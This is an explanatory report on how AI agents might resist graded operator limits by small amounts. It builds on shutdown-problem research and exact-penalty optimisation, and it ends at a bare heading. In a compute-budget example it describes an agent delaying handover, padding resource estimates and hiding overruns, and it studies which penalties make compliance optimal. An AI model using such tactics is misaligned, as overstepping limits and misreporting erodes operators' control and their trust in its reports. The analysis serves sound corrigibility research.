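# Marginal analysis of resistance when AI agents can resist restrictions by small amounts

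## Restrictions that can be resisted by degrees

Marginal analysis of resistance is the study of how an AI agent responds to a limit on its resources when it can resist that limit by any amount, however small. An agent is an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as running programs, spending money, booking machines or writing to people. "Marginal" is used as in economics, for the effect of one more small unit of something. The operator (the person or company running the agent) sets the limit, which might be a cap on computing power, a spending allowance, a set of access rights or a closing time. The worry is that if the agent has any use for what the operator has withheld, and resisting very slightly has almost no downside, then resisting very slightly looks like the agent's best choice, and perfect compliance would seem to happen only by chance.

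No published paper seems to set out that argument in full. Its parts come from research on the shutdown problem, which concerns agents that can interfere with their own off switch, and from standard optimisation mathematics.

### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked how to build an agent that has no incentive to resist correction. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, tends to repair its safety measures when these break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes or builds other systems. Because this is a lot to formalise, they studied one small part of it, an agent with a shutdown button. Shutdown is a crude form of correction, but they used it as a toy model of correction in general, not as a proposal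 for real machines, so results about the button may also be relevant to budgets.

In the model, the agent takes an action, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent sees what they did and takes a final action. The agent maximises expected utility, meaning it gives every outcome a numerical score and picks the action with the highest average score, weighted by probability. The score comes from the agent's ordinary task unless the programmers press the button, in which case the agent earns a fixed payoff for shutting down.

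That payoff is hard to choose. Soares and colleagues proved that if it is too low, the agent will sacrifice some task value to keep the programmers from pressing the button, and if it is too high, the agent will sacrifice some to get the button pressed. Suppose, as an invented example, that normal operation is worth 100 to the agent and the button has an even chance of being pressed. The agent can shift that chance by ten percentage points in either direction, but doing so lowers the value of normal operation by 2. The agent then does best by leaving the button alone as long as the shutdown payoff is between 88 and 108. If interference lowers the value by only 0.2, this safe range shrinks to between 98.8 and 100.8, and if the loss is 0.02, to between 99.88 and 100.08. Soares and colleagues make the general point in a footnote that the less the agent gives up by manipulating the button, the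 closer the payoff has to be to the one value that balances the two cases. In the example, the width of the safe range is proportional to the loss from interfering divided by the resulting change in probability.

### Why useful agents care about the button

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) restated the puzzle in terms of preferences, so that it covers more than agents with a utility function. The task is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the last requirement the puzzle would be trivial, since an inert machine meets the other two. Here, saying that an agent "wants" or "prefers" something only describes how it acts, as when a chess program acts as if it wanted checkmate.

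In the setting for the First Theorem, the agent has three options. It can leave the button alone, in which case there is some chance that the humans press it. It can also try to prevent the pressing, which lowers that chance, or try to cause it, which raises the chance. Nothing else changes: interfering uses no resources, and the agent does not mind interfering as such. The theorem also makes a few mild assumptions about the agent: its preferences are not circular, it can think one step ahead, and it prefers better odds of better outcomes. Under these assumptions, Thornley proved that an agent that prefers the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and that one that prefers it pressed will reliably try to cause it.

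The proof is close to common sense. Preventing and leaving alone lead to the same two outcomes, and preventing puts more of the probability on the outcome the agent likes better. The theorem sets no minimum, either on how strong the preference must be or on how much the interference must achieve. If leaving the button alone means a 50 per cent chance of shutdown and preventing means 49.9 per cent, the agent still prevents. (A Third Theorem extends the worry to agents that must pay for their interference.)

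So this result doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about the button. The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely lack such a preference. It assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent and complete. Completeness means that between any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Exact indifference ends as soon as one option gets slightly better or worse.

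Thornley illustrates it with an agent whose job is to discover facts. Suppose it can have a short run or a long run before shutdown, and can discover zero to five facts in either. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer among short runs, and likewise among long runs. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, then it must prefer that short run to a long run with one fact, and must prefer a long run with three facts to that short run. So it can be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run. Of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one, the agent can be indifferent in at most 6, and in the other 30 or more it has a preference about when it shuts down. Thornley concedes that the example is too neat. Still, any agent with complete preferences that makes many fine distinctions among runs of the same length will also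 make many among runs of different lengths.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) combines this result with the one from 2015. If an agent lacks a preference between some short run and some long run, making the long run any better or the short run any worse leads it to prefer the long run, and it might then resist shutdown. The opposite change might lead it to seek shutdown. Only exact equality rules out both. "Per the theorems, what we want is a knife edge," Thornley writes, adding that designers will rarely get it. In this report, a knife edge is a condition that holds at one exact value of some quantity and fails after any small change to it. Utility indifference, a technique for holding an agent at the balance point, and Thornley's own proposal of neutrality, which gives up complete preferences, are both attempts to avoid relying on luck to meet such a condition.

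Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions whether the theorems carry over to the cases people worry about. He replaces the button with a request to shut down, which changes the agent's situation. The request is evidence that carrying on may do harm. It also gives an agent that cares about human preferences a reason to avoid disobeying, which casts doubt on the assumption that the agent is indifferent to interference as such. Thorstad does not dispute the proof of the First Theorem, but argues that the theorem needs further assumptions to support fears of catastrophe, about what agents believe and how far they respect what people want. This caveat also applies to graded restrictions, because a budget cut can carry information in the same way.

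### From a button to a budget

Most of the limits that operators place on working systems come in degrees, unlike a stop button, which is either pressed or not. There is a case for relying on these limits more. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on how to govern AI agents, starts from the same theorems and argues that if no one can guarantee a stop from inside the agent, regulation should move towards gates and permissions that constrain what a system can do before anyone needs to stop it. A permission can be wider or narrower, and an agent can overstep it by a lot or by very little.

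The shutdown literature has at least one case of resistance by degrees. Thornley considers an agent that has a 10 per cent chance of escaping early shutdown if it allows the humans to go ahead. Resisting with many resources would raise the chance to 90 per cent, and resisting with few would raise it to 10.01 per cent. Thornley argues that an agent of the proposed kind would never resist with many resources when it could resist with few, and finds this reassuring because such feeble resistance will almost never succeed. That seems right about safety in a single case. But resisting with few resources still raises the chance of escape by a hundredth of a percentage point, and the marginal argument is about this small increase.

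One example will serve from here on. An engineering firm uses an AI agent to run simulations. The agent has had 1,000 GPU-hours of computing a week, a GPU-hour being one graphics processor running for one hour. The operator cuts this to 800. The agent has no way to overrule the decision, but it has some say over how the cut takes effect, and it can win back part of what it lost:

- by delay, if it starts one more long job just before the new limit applies and lets the job run on afterwards;
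- by padded estimates, if the operator exempts unfinished work from the cut and the agent reports that the unfinished work needs a little more than it does;
- by slow handover, if it releases the surplus processors a few minutes later than it could.

The agent can do all of this without breaking into anything, and it can do each in smaller amounts. For example, it can hold on to a processor for an hour, a minute or a second.

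The authorised capacity, c₀, is the amount of computing that the operator permits, here 800 GPU-hours. Resistance, r, is how far the agent goes in weakening, delaying or getting round the restriction. It is continuous and starts at zero, and its natural measure in this example is the number of GPU-hours that the agent recovers. Holding one processor for six minutes too long gives r = 0.1. Exact compliance means r = 0, and small amounts of resistance are not rounded down to zero.

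V is the value that the agent's goal places on computing, so V(c₀ + r) is the value of a week with 800 + r GPU-hours. There need be nothing selfish or sinister in it. More simulations make for better designs, and an agent that cares only about good designs will have a V that rises with computing power. C(r) is the cost to the agent of resisting by r: the effort and time it takes away from the simulations, the chance that the operator notices and imposes a penalty, and any aversion to resisting that training has instilled. Resisting by nothing costs nothing, so C(0) = 0. The agent's payoff is the difference:

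U(r) = V(c₀ + r) − C(r)

and the agent picks the r that makes this as large as possible. The formula simplifies a good deal. It treats the recovered hours as certain, squeezes every form of resistance onto one scale, and takes the agent to be a maximiser in the first place. Where the cost is a matter of chance, C(r) stands for the average loss.

### The condition at zero

When a smooth payoff peaks somewhere in the middle of its range, the usual test is that the slope at the peak is zero, so a step either way gains nothing. Exact compliance (r = 0) is at the end of the range, so only steps up matter there, because resistance can't go below zero. The agent could use fewer than its 800 hours, but that is a separate choice and doesn't count as negative resistance.

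A one-sided derivative measures the slope in just this situation. Take a small step h up from zero, work out how much the payoff changes, divide by h, and let h shrink:

U′(0⁺) = limit of [U(h) − U(0)] / h, as h falls to 0 from above

If the slope at r = 0 is positive, some small amount of resistance leaves the agent better off than none, so exact compliance can be optimal only if the slope is zero or negative. The slope can be negative at this optimum because r = 0 is an endpoint and the agent cannot resist any less. In the middle of the range, a negative slope would mean the agent could gain by resisting less.

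This is a special case of a standard result. According to 2025 lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, a point can minimise a smooth function over a convex set (a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points) only if the function does not initially decrease in any permitted direction. Applied to the negative of U, with every r from zero upwards permitted, this condition becomes U′(0⁺) ≤ 0. Economists use the same test when the best choice might be none of something. An appendix to *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025), an economics paper on AI and education, applies it to time spent learning a skill, where zero hours can be the best choice only if the first unit of time has no positive marginal utility.

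In that paper the test is also sufficient, because the payoffs are strictly concave, so the slope keeps falling as resistance grows. If the first small increase in resistance does not benefit the agent, no further increase will. Without concavity, passing the test at zero rules out only small amounts of resistance. Suppose 50 extra GPU-hours would let the agent run one much larger simulation, and anything less would be useless to it. The slope at zero is then zero or negative, but r = 50 may still benefit the agent greatly.

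The slope splits into two parts. One is the marginal value of capacity, written v, which is the rate at which V rises as the agent gets its first sliver of computing beyond c₀. The other is the marginal cost at zero, C′(0⁺), the rate at which cost rises as resistance leaves zero. The condition for exact compliance then reads:

v ≤ C′(0⁺)

If an agent gains 3 units per GPU-hour of extra computing and loses 5 units per GPU-hour by resisting, right from the start, it complies. If it loses only 2 units per GPU-hour at the start, it resists. Making the step smaller changes neither result, because the gain and loss shrink in proportion. In the first case, the agent gains 0.3 units and loses 0.5 for a tenth of a GPU-hour, and gains 0.03 and loses 0.05 for a hundredth. Its choice depends on how the initial loss per GPU-hour compares with the gain, just as the safe range for the shutdown payoff depended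 on how much the agent lost by interfering relative to what the interference achieved.

An operator who wants exact compliance would therefore need to know something about both sides of the inequality. The operator partly controls the cost side, through monitoring and penalties. The value side depends on the agent's goal, which may not be quite the one the designers intended, and v will change from week to week with the agent's tasks. For what range of preferences is r = 0 the agent's best choice?

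## Why any strict preference seems to produce some resistance

If the downside of resisting is flat at r = 0, not resisting is the agent's best choice only when extra computing has zero or negative marginal value to it. This conclusion depends on several assumptions that can fail, but the argument is easiest to follow if we grant them all at first.

### Deriving the best level of resistance

Close to the limit of 800 GPU-hours, the value function is roughly a straight line, so r extra GPU-hours are worth about vr to the agent, where v is the marginal value of capacity. We assume the cost of resistance is ½kr², where the positive constant k sets how quickly the cost grows and the ½ makes the slope kr. This slope is zero at r = 0, so the cost is smooth. The first small amount of resistance adds almost no cost, and each further amount adds a little more than the one before. Slow handover might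 have a cost of this shape if nobody minds a delay of a few seconds but the risk of a complaint grows as the minutes pass.

Compared with exact compliance, resisting by r then changes the agent's payoff by

U(r) − U(0) = vr − ½kr²

and the slope of this expression is v − kr. At r = 0 the slope is simply v, so if v is positive, the agent gains by resisting a little. It goes on gaining until the slope has fallen to zero, which happens when kr = v. The best level of resistance is therefore

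r = v/k

Beyond this point, each further unit costs more than it brings in. Putting v/k back into the payoff gives the agent's net gain, v²/(2k).

Take k = 1 and v = 0.01. The best level is 0.01 GPU-hours, which means keeping one processor for 36 seconds too long. The extra computing is worth 0.0001 units and resisting costs 0.00005, so the agent comes out 0.00005 ahead. The same agent would lose by resisting on a larger scale:

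| Resistance (GPU-hours) | Value gained | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | −0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.004 |
| 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000095 |

Dividing r by ten divides the value by ten but the cost by a hundred. So however small v is, the value exceeds the cost once r is below 2v/k.

A stronger disincentive to resist (a larger k) reduces resistance but never to zero. With k = 100, the agent keeps the processor for about a third of a second, and with k = 1,000,000 for a few hundred-thousandths of a second. If computing has diminishing returns, so that its marginal value falls by b for each GPU-hour the agent gains, the best level of resistance becomes v/(k + b), which is smaller but still positive. Having several ways to resist increases the total. An agent that can delay, pad its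 estimates and hand over slowly, each of which separately lowers its utility by ½kr², will use each up to v/k and recover 3v/k in total.

The argument works for any cost function whose slope at zero is zero. The cost per unit of resistance, C(r)/r, then shrinks towards zero as r does, while the gain per unit stays close to v. So at some small r the gain per unit exceeds the cost per unit, and the agent does better by resisting that much than by complying.

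*Strict Monotonicity in Comparative Statics* (Edlin and Shannon, 1998) gives conditions under which the best choice strictly increases when a parameter rises. Baldenius and Reichelstein (2000) applied this result to pricing, where the sufficient condition is that a higher value of the parameter makes each further increase in the choice more profitable. Here a higher v meets that condition because it raises the slope v − C′(r) at every r, so an agent that values computing slightly more will resist slightly more. The exception is an agent whose best choice stays at the end of its range. For example, if v rises from −2 to −1, r stays at zero.

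### Small bets and small tax evasions

The closest well-known argument is about gambling. According to *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, an economics paper, Arrow (1971) showed that anyone who maximises expected utility, and whose utility function is differentiable (has a definite slope everywhere), will want a small enough stake in any bet that pays off on average, even if they dislike risk. The average winnings grow in proportion to the stake, while the harm from the risk grows roughly with its square, so when the stake is small enough, the winnings outweigh the harm. The agent's calculation is the same, with r as the stake and ½kr² as the harm from risk.

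The paper also argues that such a person would be nearly indifferent to risk even at large stakes, and that diminishing marginal utility of wealth therefore can't plausibly explain people's aversion to risking $10, $100 or $1,000. Arrow's result holds for the smooth maximisers he described, but people who turn down small favourable bets don't seem to be such maximisers. An AI agent may not be one either, so the marginal argument may not apply to it.

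Tax evasion is an even closer comparison, because people can break the rule by degrees. *An Evasive Topic*, a review of the theory, begins with a 1972 model by Allingham and Sandmo in which a risk-averse taxpayer decides what to report by maximising expected utility. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tax rate is 30 per cent and the tax office catches one evader in ten, who then pays the tax plus an equal penalty. Hiding a dollar gains 30 cents nine times out of ten and loses 30 cents the other time, for an average gain of 24 cents. By Arrow's result, everyone facing these odds should hide at least a little. But the review uses alternative assumptions about taxpayers' preferences to address why people evade at all (the "extensive margin"), which suggests that the basic model explains how much people evade better than why some evade nothing.

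### Finer choices leave less room for compliance

Models of the shutdown problem usually give the agent a yes-or-no choice about resisting. Suppose k is still 1 and the agent must either hand a processor over on time or keep it for a full extra hour. Keeping it brings in v and costs 0.5, so the agent complies for every v up to 0.5. If the agent can instead keep the processor for any length of time, it complies only if v is zero or negative. An agent with v = 0.3 therefore switches from complying to resisting, even though its goal and the cost of each amount of resistance haven't changed.

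There are also cases in between. If the agent can only resist in steps of size s, its first step pays once v exceeds ½ks. With k = 1, the range of values for which it complies shrinks as the steps get finer:

| Smallest possible step | Highest v at which the agent complies |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.5 |
| 1 minute | about 0.0083 |
| 1 second | about 0.00014 |
| No minimum | 0 |

The safe range for the shutdown payoff in the work of Soares and colleagues shrank in a similar way, because the agent came to lose less by interfering. Here the agent loses as much as before for any given amount of resistance, but it has more options for resistance close to zero.

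Letting the agent choose any amount does make large violations less likely. At v = 0.6, an agent that must choose between nothing and an hour keeps the processor for the whole hour, while one that can choose any amount gives it back after 36 minutes. Many operators would accept frequent small overruns to avoid occasional large ones, so losing exact compliance doesn't necessarily reduce safety.

Small amounts of resistance are also easy to miss when the definition of compliance is all-or-nothing. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) defines not resisting shutdown by whether the agent ends up shut down. The paper acknowledges that an agent can meet this definition while resisting temporarily, even by improperly influencing the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later. Carey and Everitt's (2023) stricter definition, "shutdown instructability",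 excludes such agents. Under the looser definition, the engineering firm's agent could start one more long job just before the cut and still count as compliant, because it eventually gets down to 800 GPU-hours.

### When the agent can also use less

An agent with a negative v has no reason to resist, but it will want to give up capacity if it can. For example, v could be negative if the agent has to pay for electricity out of the project's budget and the last of its 800 GPU-hours isn't worth the bill. Let x be the agent's usage minus 800 hours, and suppose that deviating in either direction carries a penalty of ½kx². The best x is again v/k, so with k = 1 and v = −0.01 the agent uses 0.01 GPU-hours less than the operator authorised. It uses exactly 800 only if v is zero.

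A computing budget is normally a ceiling, so every v at or below zero is safe, and few operators would object if the agent used less than its budget. A negative v would matter if the operator wanted the agent to hit a target, such as keeping a service running until six o'clock and then stopping. It also matters for a shutdown button, where an agent can fail whether v is above or below zero.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent that makes cars and has a stop button. A correcting term in the agent's utility function removes its usual stake in whether someone presses the button, but the agent can take an action that presses or disables the button and multiplies car production by some factor. If the factor is below 1, the agent leaves the button alone. If it is exactly 1, the agent is indifferent, and if it is even slightly above 1, the agent prefers to press or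 disable the button.

The safe range for a budget ceiling offers limited reassurance because it covers only agents that have no use for more computing. If the firm's agent was making good use of all 1,000 GPU-hours before the cut, its v at 800 is most likely positive. A limit that the agent doesn't want to exceed hardly restricts it, so the limits that matter will tend to be those where v is positive.

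Even at v = 0, the agent complies only because resistance has a cost. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers an agent that utility indifference is supposed to make indifferent to being shut down. If avoiding its shutdown button has a slight cost, the agent lets itself be shut down. If avoiding the button has a slight benefit, perhaps because the button's hardware is useful for something else, the agent avoids it. If the agent is exactly indifferent, its preferred action will often be undefined. In the GPU example, an agent with v = 0 and no costs would be indifferent among all levels of resistance, including zero.

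### Where the assumptions fail

Textbook optimisation usually starts from strong assumptions. In the lecture slides *Monotone Comparative Statics*, Li assumes that the payoff is twice continuously differentiable and strictly concave, and that the best choice lies inside the permitted range, before setting the slope to zero. The argument for some resistance needs only a positive slope at r = 0, but an agent can strictly prefer more capacity even when its payoff has no positive slope there.

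Suppose the firm's simulations each take 50 GPU-hours and an unfinished simulation is worthless. The agent can run 16 of them with 800 GPU-hours and 20 with 1,000, so it strictly prefers 1,000. But it has no use for 800.1, so its value function is locally flat just above the limit and v is zero. Even a strict preference for every extra second of computing doesn't guarantee a positive slope. If r extra GPU-hours are worth r³, more is always better, but the slope at r = 0 is zero, and with k = 1 the gain is smaller than the cost for every r between 0 and 0.5. A preference for more capacity therefore doesn't always produce a little resistance. The argument needs a positive marginal value at the limit.

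This gap closes when the agent can influence chances rather than amounts. Under the assumptions of Thornley's First Theorem, an agent that prefers an outcome also prefers a better chance of it. Suppose the agent with 50-hour simulations can pad a report to slightly raise the chance that the operator reverses the cut. Let D be the value of having 1,000 GPU-hours instead of 800. Raising the chance by p is worth pD to an expected-utility maximiser, so the gain is proportional to p however small p is. If the effort of raising the chance by p lowers the agent's utility by ½kp², the best increase is D/k (or the increase that makes reversal certain, if that is smaller), which is positive whenever D is. An agent with no use for another 36 seconds of computing may still value a slightly better chance of another 200 hours. This assumes that even tiny efforts change the chance, but some padding may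 be too slight to influence the operator at all.

A zero slope doesn't guarantee compliance either. Suppose there are increasing returns, so that r extra GPU-hours are worth ar², for some positive number a. The slope at zero is zero, but the net gain is

ar² − ½kr² = (a − k/2)r²

and resistance pays if a exceeds k/2. With k = 1 and a = 0.6, resisting by 0.1 gains the agent 0.001 and resisting by 1 gains it 0.1. The gain keeps growing, so the agent resists as much as it can. With a = 0.4 it complies.

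A locally flat value function rules out small gains like these but not large ones. Suppose extra capacity is worth nothing below 0.5 GPU-hours, because the agent needs another half hour to finish a simulation, and is worth B at or above that amount. With k = 1, resisting by 0.5 reduces the agent's utility by 0.125, so the agent benefits overall if B exceeds 0.125. If B is 0.2, it keeps the processor for exactly an extra half hour, for a net gain of 0.075. It never resists by a small amount, so an operator who only tested whether it would overrun by a few minutes would conclude that it was fully compliant.

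For r = 0 to be a best choice, the agent must have nothing to gain from any level of resistance open to it:

V(c₀ + r) − V(c₀) ≤ C(r) for every possible r

A small positive v no longer leads to resistance if the cost of resistance rises at a positive rate from the first unit, or if any resistance carries a fixed cost. How often real costs are smooth at zero is an empirical question.

The argument also assumes that the agent's value function is the same before and after the cut. Thorstad illustrates the problem with his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog's unconditional preference is to eat the thing, but its preference given his request is to drop it. Similarly, an agent might value a 900th GPU-hour when it is unrestricted, but not after the operator has said no. The v in the formula must therefore be the marginal value after the agent has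 learned of the restriction.

Lastly, the argument assumes that the agent always takes the best option, even if it is only slightly better. Thornley makes the same kind of assumption: an agent that strictly prefers one available action to another will reliably not choose the other. On this assumption, the agent acts on a gain of 0.00005 as reliably as on a gain of 50. Real agents are probably less precise, but imprecision alone wouldn't produce exact compliance, because an agent that chose at random among nearly equal levels of resistance would almost never choose zero. Exact compliance would be more likely if the agent complied by default and never looked for gains this small.

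### The revealed-preference argument

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, an online essay, reaches a similar difficulty by working backwards from the behaviour people want from an agent to the preferences that could produce it. These are revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what the agent will and won't make sacrifices for.

Suppose the agent can sometimes spend resources to have its shutdown button pressed or to keep it unpressed. It should do neither, but it should spend resources to do its job better while the button is unpressed. Let A1 and A2 be two possible results with the button unpressed, where A2 is better, and let B1 be a result with the button pressed. If the agent won't spend resources to move between A1 and B1 in either direction, it seems to value them equally, and the same goes for A2 and B1. Then A1 and A2 must have the same value, but the agent does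 spend resources to get from A1 to A2. No agent with complete preferences can fit this pattern. In a comment on the essay, Thornley agrees and compares the point to his Second Theorem.

For the engineering firm, A1 could be a poor design produced without the cut, A2 a better design also produced without it, and B1 a design produced under it. The operator wants the agent to work towards better designs with or without the cut, and to spend nothing on influencing whether the cut applies.

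The conclusion is that a well-behaved agent must have incomplete preferences, but the marginal argument assumes complete ones, because its payoff U(r) gives every outcome a single number. If the agent has no preference between more and less capacity, and a slight improvement to either doesn't create one, there is no v to put into the formula. In the essay, lacking a preference means that the agent won't give up either option to get the other. Thornley instead defines it as choosing between the two at random, and associates the essay's kind of definition with Wentworth and Lorell (2023), among others.

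Incomplete preferences may not be enough, because the agent could make offsetting trades. It might commit in advance to turning some A1 outcomes into B1 and an equal share of B1 outcomes into A2. In an example from a comment on the essay, the chance that the button is pressed (B) stays at 50 per cent, but the chance of the worse unpressed outcome (A1) falls from 40 to 10 per cent and the chance of the better one (A2) rises from 10 to 40. The agent has caused some presses and prevented as many others, which the essay calls trammelling. The same commenter doubts that ordinary training could produce a reliable enough gap in the agent's preferences, because "the result has to be exact rather than approximate".

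The revealed-preference argument also depends on how much effort interfering takes. Suppose an agent with ordinary, complete preferences values A1 at 10, B1 at 10.5 and A2 at 11, and any change takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.6. The agent will move from A1 to A2, which gains 1, but not from A1 to B1 or from B1 to A2, which each gain only 0.5. This is exactly how its designers would like it to behave. If the effort falls to 0.4, the agent will make any of the three moves. The essay's argument therefore works only if interfering takes little effort compared with the differences in value between outcomes. In the marginal argument, the effort increases smoothly, so the first step takes little enough effort to be worthwhile for any positive v.

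## How costs, penalties and thresholds can make full compliance optimal

An agent that values extra computing will still comply fully if any amount of resistance, however small, costs it at least as much as it gains. The smooth cost ½kr² doesn't meet this condition for any positive v, but some other cost functions make r = 0 the best choice for a range of preferences.

### A cost that starts at a positive rate

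Suppose the engineering firm charges the agent's project a fee for every second that a processor runs late. With the smooth cost still in place, the total cost of resistance is

C(r) = κr + ½kr²

where κ (kappa) is the fee per GPU-hour, measured on the same scale as V. This is a kinked cost. Staying within the limit is free and going over it costs the agent at the rate κ immediately, so a graph of cost against usage has a corner at 800 hours.

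Resisting by r now changes the agent's payoff by

U(r) − U(0) = (v − κ)r − ½kr²

If v is no larger than κ, the slope, v − κ − kr, is negative for every positive r, so the agent does best at r = 0. If v is larger, the agent resists until the slope falls to zero. The best level of resistance is therefore zero or (v − κ)/k, whichever is larger.

With k = 1 and κ = 0.05, an agent with v = 0.01 complies fully. An agent with v = 0.08 resists by 0.03 GPU-hours, keeping one processor for 108 seconds, compared with 288 seconds under the smooth cost alone. Taking smaller steps doesn't help the first agent, because the fee shrinks in proportion to the gain and so remains larger than it.

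So exact compliance can hold across a range of preferences. Here it holds for every v up to 0.05. The firm can be somewhat wrong about the agent's preferences, and v can change from week to week, as long as v stays below the fee.

A fee can also make an agent hit a target exactly, which the smooth cost does only when v is zero. If the firm charges κ = 0.05 per unit of deviation in either direction, the agent hits the target for any v between −0.05 and 0.05.

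### A fixed cost for any resistance

Some costs don't depend on how much the agent resists. The firm might suspend the agent for an hour after any overrun, however short, or the agent might have to falsify a log entry before it can overrun at all. Let F be this fixed cost. Resisting by any positive r then changes the agent's payoff by

vr − ½kr² − F

If the agent resists at all, its best level is still v/k, and its net gain is v²/(2k) − F. It therefore resists only if v is greater than √(2kF). With k = 1 and F = 0.005, the agent complies fully for every v up to 0.1. When v is just above 0.1, it overruns by about 0.1 GPU-hours, or six minutes, and it never chooses a shorter overrun.

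| Marginal value (v) | Resistance, smooth cost only | With κ = 0.05 | With F = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The last row shows a weakness of fixed costs. A first step of size h costs at least F, so its cost per unit is at least F/h, which grows without limit as h shrinks. Every agent therefore passes the test at r = 0, however large its v. But an agent with v = 0.12 gains 0.0072 by resisting for a little over seven minutes, which is more than the fixed cost of 0.005. The fixed cost prevents small amounts of resistance without reducing larger ones.

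The effect of a cost also depends on how often the agent incurs it. At v = 0.01 the agent would gain only 0.00005 a week by resisting, so a weekly cost of 0.005 is more than enough to deter it. If the cost is a one-off, such as the effort of finding out which reports the operator checks, the agent recovers it after 100 weeks. A cost also deters less when a single cost covers several kinds of resistance. An agent that expects the same suspension however it resists may as well delay, pad its estimates and hand over slowly all at once. With three equally useful methods covered by one cost, the highest v at which the agent complies falls from 0.1 to about 0.058.

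### Exact penalties in optimisation

The contrast between smooth and kinked costs is well known in optimisation, where people often replace a constraint with a penalty for violating it. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a textbook chapter, describes the quadratic penalty, which adds a multiple of the square of each violation to the quantity being minimised. Analysts usually have to solve a sequence of these problems, increasing the multiple each time. A nonsmooth exact penalty can replace the sequence with a single problem, although the kink may make that problem difficult to solve.

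A penalty is "exact" if the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), a paper on training agents under safety limits, explains that smooth penalties such as the quadratic are typically exact only as their weight goes to infinity, while certain nonsmooth penalties are exact at a finite weight, under some further conditions. In the GPU example, a fee of 0.01 per GPU-hour stops an agent with v = 0.01 from overrunning, but no finite k does.

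The theory also gives the minimum penalty rate. A Lagrange multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable result improves as a constraint is loosened. Belouadah and colleagues describe a training method called P3O, which applies no penalty while an agent stays within its limits and a penalty of κ for each unit of violation. This penalty is exact once κ is at least as large as the largest multiplier. For a single computing budget, the multiplier is the marginal value of capacity, v, so this is the same as the condition for exact compliance, v ≤ κ.

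*A unifying theory of exactness of linear penalty functions II* (2018) states that an exact penalty term must in general be nonsmooth at the solution. Here, if a penalty is zero everywhere within the limit and smooth across it, its slope at the limit must be zero, so it can't offset a positive v.

A penalty without a corner can still produce full compliance if it begins before the limit. Augmented Lagrangian methods, which Belouadah and colleagues also describe, use this idea. In a simplified version for the GPU agent, the penalty is quadratic with k = 1 but starts at 799.95 hours, so its slope at 800 hours is 0.05. An agent with v = 0.01 stops at 799.96 hours. It complies but leaves unused 0.04 GPU-hours that it could have used under a kinked cost. An agent with v = 0.08 exceeds the limit by 0.03 hours, as it does under the kinked cost. Compliance therefore depends on the penalty's slope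 at the limit, whether or not the penalty has a corner there.

#### When the exact weight is too low

A fee equal to v may be too low if the agent gains from resistance in jumps. *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011) gives conditions under which minimising the penalised objective has the same solution as minimising the original objective within its constraints. The objective must be convex, which for an agent maximising V corresponds to marginal returns that never increase. The constraints must also be well behaved, and at least one option must fall strictly within the limits.

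The agent in the earlier example needs another half hour to finish a simulation worth 0.2. Its v is zero at the limit, so even a tiny κ passes the test there. But with κ = 0.05 and k = 1, overrunning by half an hour gains 0.2 at a total cost of 0.15, so the agent still overruns. It complies only once the fee reaches 0.15 per GPU-hour. Without the smooth cost, the fee would have to be at least the highest average gain per GPU-hour at any level of resistance, which here is 0.4.

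The operator may not know that figure or v, but could start with a low fee and raise it after each overrun. Suppose v = 0.08 and k = 1, and the fee starts at zero and rises each week by half of the latest overrun. The agent overruns by 0.08 GPU-hours in the first week, then by 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 and so on, without ever reaching zero. If the fee rises by the full overrun instead, the agent complies from the second week.

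Primal-dual methods in machine learning adjust a multiplier in a similar way during training, but Belouadah and colleagues point out that the adjustment tends to lag. The agent breaks its limits while the multiplier is too small and becomes too cautious once the multiplier is too large, so its behaviour swings back and forth. Their own method adds a quadratic correction to speed up recovery from violations. The correction vanishes at the limit, so the multiplier still has to supply the penalty's slope there. If an operator raises fees in response to overruns, an agent that foresees this also has a reason to hide its overruns.

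#### Penalties in language-model training

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) applied an exact-penalty approach to language models in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. They train a model to maximize its helpfulness score minus a penalty, which applies only when its average harmfulness score exceeds a threshold and equals a fixed weight λ times the excess. Their theorem guarantees that the best model for this objective exceeds the threshold by at most ε if λ is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a weight of 100 limits the excess to 0.01 and a weight of 1,000 limits it to 0.001.

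This guarantee does not require knowledge of marginal values. The penalty for exceeding the threshold by more than ε would be larger than the whole range of rewards, so exceeding it by that much could never be optimal, whether the gains come smoothly or in jumps. The guarantee does not ensure exact compliance, although a finite weight may well achieve it when the conditions for an exact penalty hold. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate fixed weight and report that it is enough to keep safety high.

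Their constraint applies to the average over responses, so a model can satisfy it while exceeding the threshold on individual ones. A computing limit with the same form would let the agent use 810 hours one week and 790 the next. An exact penalty also determines only which behaviour would score best in training. Training may not find that behaviour, and the trained agent may not attach a cost of κ to resisting in situations it never met in training.

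### Why taxpayers start to evade

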